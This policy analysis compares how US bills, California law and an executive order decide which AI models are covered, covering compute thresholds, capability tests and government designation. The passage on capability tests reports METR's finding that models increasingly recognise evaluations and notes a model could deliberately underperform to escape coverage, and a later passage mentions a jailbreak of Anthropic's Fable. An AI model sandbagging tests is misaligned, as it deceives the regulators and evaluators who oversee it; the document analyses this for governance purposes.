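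After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature dropped the performance condition and added a minimum cost. The final version covered a model only if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer had to make a reasonable assessment of the cost, using average cloud prices at the start of training. The cost condition initially excluded no models, because any training run of that size cost more than $100 million, but it would have excluded more and more as chips became cheaper.

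On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations takes about 83 million chip-hours. The final SB 1047 would have covered the resulting model if chips cost $2 an hour, for a total of $167 million, but not if they cost $1 an hour, for a total of $83 million. Because the bill used the price at the start of training, two identical runs that began before and after a price cut could have had different legal consequences.

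The table applies the four definitions to some hypothetical models. All but the last are general-purpose models.

| Model | Executive Order 14110 placeholder | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, training cost $167 million | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, training cost $83 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
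| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, expected to match a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP, trained mainly on DNA sequences | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

"Or" also makes a trigger harder to apply. Under the May 2024 version, a developer with a count of 5 × 10^25 operations still had to predict how its model would compare with those of 2024. Under the final version, a developer below either threshold could ignore the other test. "And" gives a company a reason to dispute whichever figure is closer to its threshold, because falling below either one is enough to avoid coverage. In this case, the cost figure depended partly on the company's own assessment.

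The final SB 1047 also had a separate rule that covered a fine-tuned model if it started from a covered model and the new training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The 400-billion-parameter model would not have qualified under this rule, because its base model was below 10^26 operations and its later training took only 6 × 10^24. The bill would have covered it only if "trained" in the main definition included later training, which SB 53 now explicitly counts.

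SB 53 has neither the performance alternative nor the minimum training cost. Its financial condition is based on the developer's revenue, and a company with low revenue is exempt only from the law's stricter duties. SB 1047 would have exempted a model entirely if it cost little enough to train.

### Who would be covered under the bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would add federal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

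The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most elaborate published rule on coverage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July 2026. That version uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and, as in California, counts the compute used in later training. It sorts developers by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

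Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports. Large ones would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and register with the new regulator. Very large ones would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether they were keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

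Adding spending to the test changes which companies count as large. The companies in the next table are hypothetical, and each has trained a frontier model.

| Annual revenue | AI spending over three years | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $400 million | Large | Basic duties only |
| $100 million | $3 billion | Basic duties only | Large |
| None | $3 billion | Basic duties only | Basic duties only |
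| $10 billion | $30 billion | Large | Very large |

The FRONTIER test is better at identifying a young company that spends heavily and sells little. But its higher tiers require both revenue and spending above a threshold, so a laboratory funded entirely by investors stays in the lowest tier even if it spends $3 billion on AI. Requiring only one of the two would move that laboratory to a higher tier, along with the company in the first row, which has high revenue but a modest AI budget.

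The July bill also differs from SB 53 on timing. Developers would recalculate their tier on the first of every month rather than once a year, and a company that became large would have at least 90 days to publish its framework. The bill covers a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model but does not mention what the company intends, so it is less clear than in California whether a company halfway through a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations already has the status.

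A revised bill may not keep these tiers. Trahan released a summary of it on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, which Hashim and colleagues call the least prescriptive of the three proposals. They do not mention any thresholds for it, so the July figures are best read as the sponsors' opening position.

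The July version of the bill, since revised, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in areas such as transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. This makes the comparison with California more important, because if one of the proposals passed, a developer might have to classify itself separately under federal and state rules, and could be large under one but not the other.

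Senator Adam Schiff introduced the second proposal, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline through Jacobs's office in November. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. Hashim and colleagues describe the models these two proposals cover only as "advanced" or "frontier" and give no figure for compute or revenue.

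The coverage rule would matter more under both proposals than it does in California. A developer that wrongly believes it is below SB 53's threshold may fail to publish a transparency report and a safety framework. Under MONITOR, a developer that made the same mistake would put a model on the market without the required approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, testing would come before internal use, so the regulator would need to know about a model before its developer began using it. The draft would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how fast the resources that go into them grow. The center could hardly enforce such a limit without information about training runs in progress.

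### Finding a model that its developer did not count

A developer can comply with California's SB 53 without publishing its training compute, because the transparency report does not have to include it. A developer that wrongly believes it is below the threshold publishes nothing. The act also does not require developers to keep a record of their compute count.

An outsider can try to estimate a model's training compute roughly, using the formula if the company has disclosed the number of active parameters and training tokens. Otherwise, a journalist might learn that 20,000 chips ran for about 140 days and assume that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which gives 9.7 × 10^25 operations. But if the true speed was 10% higher, the total was 1.06 × 10^26. Such estimates can show that a company is far above the threshold when it claims to be below it, but they are too imprecise to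 settle a case like that of the 400-billion-parameter model, where the dispute is over 6% of the total.

Some employees can detect violations more easily because they have seen the training logs. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the act and reports it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

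However, covered employees include only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who runs the chips and knows the total compute may have no such responsibility, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The July FRONTIER Act was weaker still. It offered whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

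Registration gives an authority a list of companies to supervise. New York has begun to compile one, and the July FRONTIER Act would have created a public registry. Outside evaluators can inspect nonpublic records. But a company registers or hires an evaluator only if it accepts that the law applies to it. These measures therefore help an authority check whether a covered developer is performing its duties, but are much less useful for finding a developer that has miscounted its compute or is hiding a model.

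To find such a company, a law has to require information from companies that believe they are below the threshold, or from someone other than the developer. Executive Order 14110 partly took the second approach. It told the Commerce Department to set reporting conditions for both models and computing clusters, the large groups of connected chips used to train them. A cluster's owner is often not the company training the model, so the owner's records could contradict the developer's account.

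California's legislature recognised the problem but did not solve it. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. One option would be to require developers to report their compute at a lower threshold, such as 5 × 10^25 operations. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would then have had to report its first run, and officials would have known to ask how much further training it planned.

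## How well training compute picks out the models the law is aimed at

Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability to cause serious harm. The reasoning is that more compute makes a model better at predicting text, that better prediction makes it more capable, and that greater capability makes it more dangerous. This is true on average, but each step has exceptions, so a model's legal status could be a poor guide to how dangerous it is even if the developer counts every operation correctly.

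### From operations to danger

The first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Researchers then test the model on text it has not seen and call the size of its errors the loss. Models trained with more compute generally have a lower loss, and the relation is regular enough that developers can use it to plan training runs.

The relationship between training compute and capability is much less regular between companies that use different methods. xAI pretrained its Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

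Models with similarly low losses can also differ in how much they can do after further training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts operations used for reinforcement learning the same as any others, regardless of how much more they add to the model's abilities.

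The link between capability and risk is the weakest. If two models are equally good at finding flaws in software, one that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards is more dangerous. Risk also depends on the kind of capability. A small model trained on biological sequences, for which Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower threshold, might do harm that a much larger chatbot could not.

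### How many models a fixed threshold will cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would pass the European and American thresholds by the end of 2028. They started from the total computing power available for AI because they expected it to strongly constrain the number of large models and to be fairly simple to forecast.

They assumed that this total would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other uses.

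Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute. The largest model's own share varies from year to year, so they let it range from 5% to 50%. A simulation then drew models at random from each size band until it had used up the band's compute. They ran it 1,000 times, and the table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

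| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against data from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% interval. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes those years, so the test is weaker than it sounds. They also warn that their source, a database of "notable" models, omits some models, so the medians are probably too low. The number of models a law covers could also differ from these estimates. For instance, the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, but it might regulate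 companies that modify someone else's model.

The database belongs to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. The institute's own projection, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), was similar, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure ranged from about 10 to about 80, depending on how aggressive the assumptions about investment were. Epoch AI counts each training run once. It treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated every such variant as a new model would cover more models.

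Nobody outside the companies can yet say whether these forecasts were right for 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which seems to stop around the middle of 2025, has 33 entries, and the institute could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed the threshold. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). Our World in Data, a research publication that presents Epoch AI's figures, reported in December 2026 that about half of all notable models had no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

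The largest estimate so far is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is only twice the figure for Grok-3, which came out 19 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest run would have reached nearly 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The biggest runs may no longer be growing so quickly, in which case both forecasts are too high, or they may be among the runs without an estimate.

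Estimates of training compute are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. In a test on models whose compute was known, the inferred figures were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. An authority that relied on such estimates to find unreported models would sometimes accuse developers who had correctly calculated that their models were below the threshold.

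### Thresholds that move with the largest model

Whether a threshold becomes over-inclusive as more models cross it depends on the law's purpose. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so when eighty other models can too, and a law that covers them all is working as intended. But if the legislature is worried mainly about the newest models, whose abilities nobody has had time to explore, a law that keeps adding models far behind the frontier gives the regulator a lot of work for little benefit.

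Kumar and Manning therefore also examined "frontier-connected thresholds". For example, a regulator might announce every three months that the law covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A threshold of about a third of the largest model's compute would cover 6 to 8 a year, and a threshold of about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24. By contrast, the fixed threshold of 10^26 would add roughly 34 models in 2028 alone, judging by the difference between the medians for 2027 and 2028.

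A tenth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a relative threshold of this kind would now be almost the same as California's fixed threshold. The two would diverge when someone trained a larger model, because the relative threshold would rise. The EU threshold is already about a hundredth of the largest estimate.

A relative threshold makes one company's legal status depend on another company's training compute. A developer planning a model would need to know how much compute its biggest rival had used, which the rival may regard as a trade secret, so the regulator would have to collect the figures and publish a number. Epoch AI's database uses another relative definition, counting a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. That keeps the group small, but a developer could not be sure of its model's rank until it knew what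 everyone else had released.

Kumar and Manning say that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold would release a dangerous model's successors from regulation just because other companies had built something larger.

### Capable models below the threshold

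Developers learn to get more from each operation, so training a model of a given ability takes less compute every year. Patel and Han (2026) measured this for 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on different combinations of a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

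The two effects were mostly independent, so together they amount to a reduction of about 12.0 × 3.7 = 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. If that rate applied to large models, the compute needed after *t* years to match a model that had used 10^26 operations would be:

C(t) = 10^26 / 1.9^t

After three years, a developer could match the original model with about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The rate may well differ for large models. Patel and Han's experiments used at most 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the American threshold, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for bigger models. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, an effect their experiments could not measure.

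Distillation can reduce the compute needed for particular skills much faster. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model on answers that its own much larger model had helped to produce. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The formula C = 6ND puts the small model's training at roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold, while Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25. Mathematics suits this technique unusually well, and the result does not mean the small model matches GPT-4o in general knowledge. These limits may not reassure a legislature worried about one dangerous skill.

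A model can also perform better after training if it uses more computation on each answer. Reasoning models do this by writing out long intermediate steps before they reply. A model with 400 billion active parameters performs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10^17 to write a million. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one does not, but neither adds to the training compute.

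The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that developers were also using more reinforcement learning at the time, so longer answers cannot account for all of the faster rise. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

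Anthropic has provided the best evidence that California's threshold of 10^26 operations already misses important models. In December 2026 it disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, had used no more than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the disclosure and links to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Grok-3 had used more than four times 10^26 operations in early 2025. The Claude models that advanced the frontier while staying within the threshold were presumably more capable than Grok-3, but SB 53 would classify only Grok-3 as a frontier model.

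Anthropic did not say which models it meant, but one participant in the discussion guesses that its largest, Mythos and Fable, were trained with more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer under SB 53 and must have a safety framework, but it would not have to publish the act's transparency report for models trained with less compute than that. A company whose best models all fell below that threshold would have no duties as a frontier developer.

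### OpenAI's loss curve and the drift of a fixed number

If training methods improved at a steady rate, a legislature could allow for the improvement in advance, for example by halving the threshold every year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the rate is steady. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, and they analysed figures OpenAI published on 13 of its models since GPT-3.5.

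The figures are for log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has narrowed the next token down to. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

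The losses alone cannot show how much of this came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once. On that account, the pace of research did not change unusually, and a compute count would register part of the jump. But a threshold lowered on a fixed schedule would still have moved at the wrong times, because the improvements reached OpenAI's models in one burst.

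The curve may also exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that its shape is an artefact of measurement. He doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI's sample of code was small. Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain the discrepancy. METR describes this as a hypothesis.

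OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the data partly to propose loss as a basis for common limits. Each company would promise not to cross a given limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would account for better data and more efficient methods. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A law that relied on loss would have treated them as nearly the same.

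Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the related point that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's proposal but thinks any complete scheme would have to make up for the measure's weaknesses. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that companies held back by a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Loss would also be hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

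### A first filter or a final test

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, and that the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk. Smaller models were already outperforming larger ones. The Claude disclosure supports her on this point more strongly than any evidence available when she wrote.

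Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). As Kumar and Manning summarise it, compute serves as an initial filter to identify models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. The Institute for Law & AI has taken a similar position. A regulator needs a metric that can be measured cheaply and early, and no other metric meets both needs as well as compute. A closer examination of the model can then determine what, if anything, its developer has to do.

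This defence implies that the threshold should be low. Flagging a harmless model takes some of the developer's and the regulator's time, whereas nobody looks more closely at a dangerous model that the filter misses. Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 suggest that a threshold of 10^25 would cover about three times as many models as 10^26, a modest extra burden if the first check is quick. The lower threshold would also leave a much wider margin for catching models that use as little compute as Anthropic's.

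Heim and Koessler's defence also requires someone to take the closer look, and California's automatic trigger has no stage for this. Their argument therefore supports the EU's presumption, which a developer can contest, better than it supports SB 53.

Hooker and the defenders of thresholds disagree most about how much warning compute gives. One argument for thresholds is that dangerous abilities should appear first in the largest models, so regulators can study them before smaller developers catch up. This may still hold for the most extreme abilities. But if companies can advance the frontier with less compute than a rival used more than a year earlier, the law may not cover the first model with a dangerous ability.

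### Measured capability as the trigger

A law could instead base the status on a model's score on a capability test. Executive Order 14409 takes a similar approach to cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmark, though an official still makes the determination. For the status to attach automatically, the law would have to specify the tasks, the qualifying score, and the testing procedure in advance. It would also have to keep the tasks out of the training data, since a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill.

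Deciding how to run the test is difficult because a model's score depends on elicitation, meaning the effort testers put into getting its best performance, for instance by giving it tools, better instructions or more time. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, which Epoch AI thinks may be why recent improvements do not show up. A legal test with similar restrictions could leave a model outside the regime even though customers with better tools could do much more with it.

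Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model's work is. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported on code that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. A threshold on that benchmark would have covered some agents whose work was less useful than their scores suggested.

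Chance can decide whether a model that scores near a test threshold is covered. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least half of 200 tasks. A model with a 52% chance of solving each task would still fall short in about one test out of four. The law could require more tasks or several rounds of testing, but several rounds would need a rule for combining the results, and a developer that could choose among them would prefer the lowest score.

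METR reported in November 2026 that its researchers had used AI agents to explore 19 evaluations of alignment (how a model behaves) and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that can identify a capability test could deliberately do badly on it, and the result would look like a lack of skill, though METR's finding does not show that any model has done this. A developer that hopes to avoid regulation also has a reason not to try very hard to bring out a model's full capabilities, so a law would probably need independent testers with access to the model and a budget to do that work.

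Benchmarks also become obsolete. Lorica observes that many already have, while pretraining loss has remained informative. Once most new models score nearly perfectly on a benchmark, it no longer separates the most capable from the rest, and someone has to replace it and decide which score on the new one corresponds to the old threshold. A statute that named a particular benchmark would need regular amendment, perhaps more often than one that named a number of operations.

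A capability test also has to wait until there is a model to test, unlike a compute estimate. Early versions can give some warning, but a model may gain abilities late in training or when someone connects it to new tools. Duties that begin during training, such as SB 53's protection for whistleblowers, would therefore still need a condition that the developer can check in advance.

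## How designation by an authority works

A capability test that is too secret or too unstable to write into a statute can still help an official who decides case by case. The official can weigh a borderline score against other evidence or ask for the test to be run again. Developers lose the certainty of a fixed number, and their protection depends instead on the procedure the official has to follow.

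### The steps of a designation

Suppose an authority hears that a new model can break into bank networks. It cannot designate the model until someone opens a case. A law can let the authority open one itself, or require a request from the developer or a warning from outside experts. If only developers can open a case, only the careful ones will submit their models.

The authority needs evidence, such as test results, training records and reports of misuse. Without the power to demand it, the authority has to rely on what the developer volunteers and what outsiders can find out. A hearing lets the developer answer the evidence before the decision. The developer may be the only one who knows, for instance, that the testers used a version with its safeguards switched off. Without a hearing, the authority may discover such mistakes only after customers have lost access. But a hearing takes time,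 and a developer who knows one is coming might release the model before the authority can act.

Criteria are the legal conditions that a model must meet to be designated. Other developers can use them to predict whether their own models will be designated, and a court can check the decision against them. Written reasons explain how the evidence meets the criteria, which shows the developer what it would have to change. They also make it harder for an official to punish a company for something unrelated, because a judge who sees only the decision cannot easily tell whether it was sound or motivated by a grudge.

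The decision also needs to state when it takes effect, so that the developer can know whether its earlier sales broke the law. Publishing the decision lets customers see how it affects them and lets competitors notice if the authority treats two similar models differently.

The value of court review depends on how closely judges examine the facts and whether the designation stays in force during the review. A developer that wins in court after a year gains little if a better model replaced the designated one after six months. A designation also needs a way to end. If it expires on a fixed date, the authority must justify it again to keep it. Otherwise, the developer must persuade officials to reopen the matter, and they may be slow to do so.

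### How Executive Order 14409 handles these steps

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Through the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies for designation. The order has no procedure for opening a case against a developer that does not take part. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that the order also does not specify how officials might obtain such a developer's model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

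The evidence for designation comes from the government's own tests. Rosen and O’Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* collects several concerns about this process: it has no apparent role for independent evaluators, measures only cyber capabilities, and could overlook powerful models that companies keep for internal use.

The NSA Director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, but does not have to hear from the developer, give written reasons or set an effective date. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor adds that the order sets no deadline for answering a developer's question, and concludes that developers have little ability to contest a determination. Under section 5, the order creates no right, "substantive or procedural", that anyone can enforce against the United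 States, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if, for example, the Director skipped the consultation.

These omissions are easier to defend when the status carries no duties and giving the government 30 days of early access is optional. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define the "trusted partners" who would receive a model next or specify what happens after the 30 days. A model could therefore stay with the government and a few favoured companies indefinitely.

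The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, but section 5 preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the licensing disclaimer does not mention export controls, and that a model designated for its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for them.

### Whether the Director sets a threshold or names models

The order directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" for models that should be "designated" as covered frontier models. The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director. This seems to mean the choice of threshold, because that is the only thing the previous sentence directs anyone to determine. On this reading, the order contains a trigger with a secret threshold. The Director picks a score, and every model that reaches it is covered, even if no official ever looks at the model.

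Most commentators instead read the sentence as granting a power to name models. Rosen and O'Brien think the agencies set the threshold together and the Director then determines which models are covered. This reading explains why the order gives the threshold to three agencies in one sentence and a determination to one official in the next. It also fits the word "designated", which suggests a decision about a particular model. Alternatively, the Director might both choose the score and apply it.

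Suppose a model scores above the threshold but the Director has not yet considered it. The model is already covered if the Director only sets the threshold, but not if the Director must name each covered model. Or suppose a model falls just short overall but is unusually good at one kind of attack. A Director who names models might include it anyway, whereas a Director who only sets the threshold would have to lower the threshold for every model. Courts are unlikely to resolve which role the Director has, since the order gives nobody a right to enforce it.

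### The unpublished framework

On August 3, 2026, a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the order's deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration briefed a group of companies the next day but decided not to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark, but not the framework. The official justified the decision by saying that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

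Outsiders have had to rely on leaks from the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The second term could cover much more than the cyber capabilities that the order required officials to measure, and it is unclear how either condition relates to the classified threshold.

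The requirement that a model be closed-source exempts open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. The order contains no such exemption. The framework seems to leave out the models for which review before release matters most, because nobody can recall copies of an open model, whereas a company can switch off a closed one within hours.

Axios also reported that during the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, log who used them and limit employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which gives testers something close to the version customers will use but leaves less time to correct problems. Several officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review, so the reported framework makes the NSA Director's role no clearer than the order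 does.

Companies that missed the briefing had little information about the scheme. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some companies may stay out of the scheme because they do not know its rules. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) accepts that officials should hide details of the tests from potential attackers, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

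The public has lost another source of information. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration implements the order.

The administration has a separate, nonbinding accord with the leading developers. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

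### The June 12 letter to Anthropic

Before the White House finished the framework, the government had already forced two models off the market by other means. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the suspension covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored them on July 1.

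Commerce used an "is informed" letter. Export regulations usually apply to listed goods or to certain destinations and uses, and changing them can involve publishing a proposal and inviting comments. But they also let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately and binds only that company. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In legal theory, the letter is a constitutive act because it creates a new licence requirement.

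Rozenshtein gives the government's reasons as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. A trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

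Independent testers could have investigated much of this disagreement by giving Fable and GPT-5.5 the same tasks, but the letter's procedure did not require this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary for this reason, and added that acting after release had disrupted customers everywhere. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the action. Neither fact proves bad faith, but written reasons from the government would have made the suspicion easier to test.

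### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg made the letter public on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a mismatch between what the letter ordered and the two provisions it cites. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

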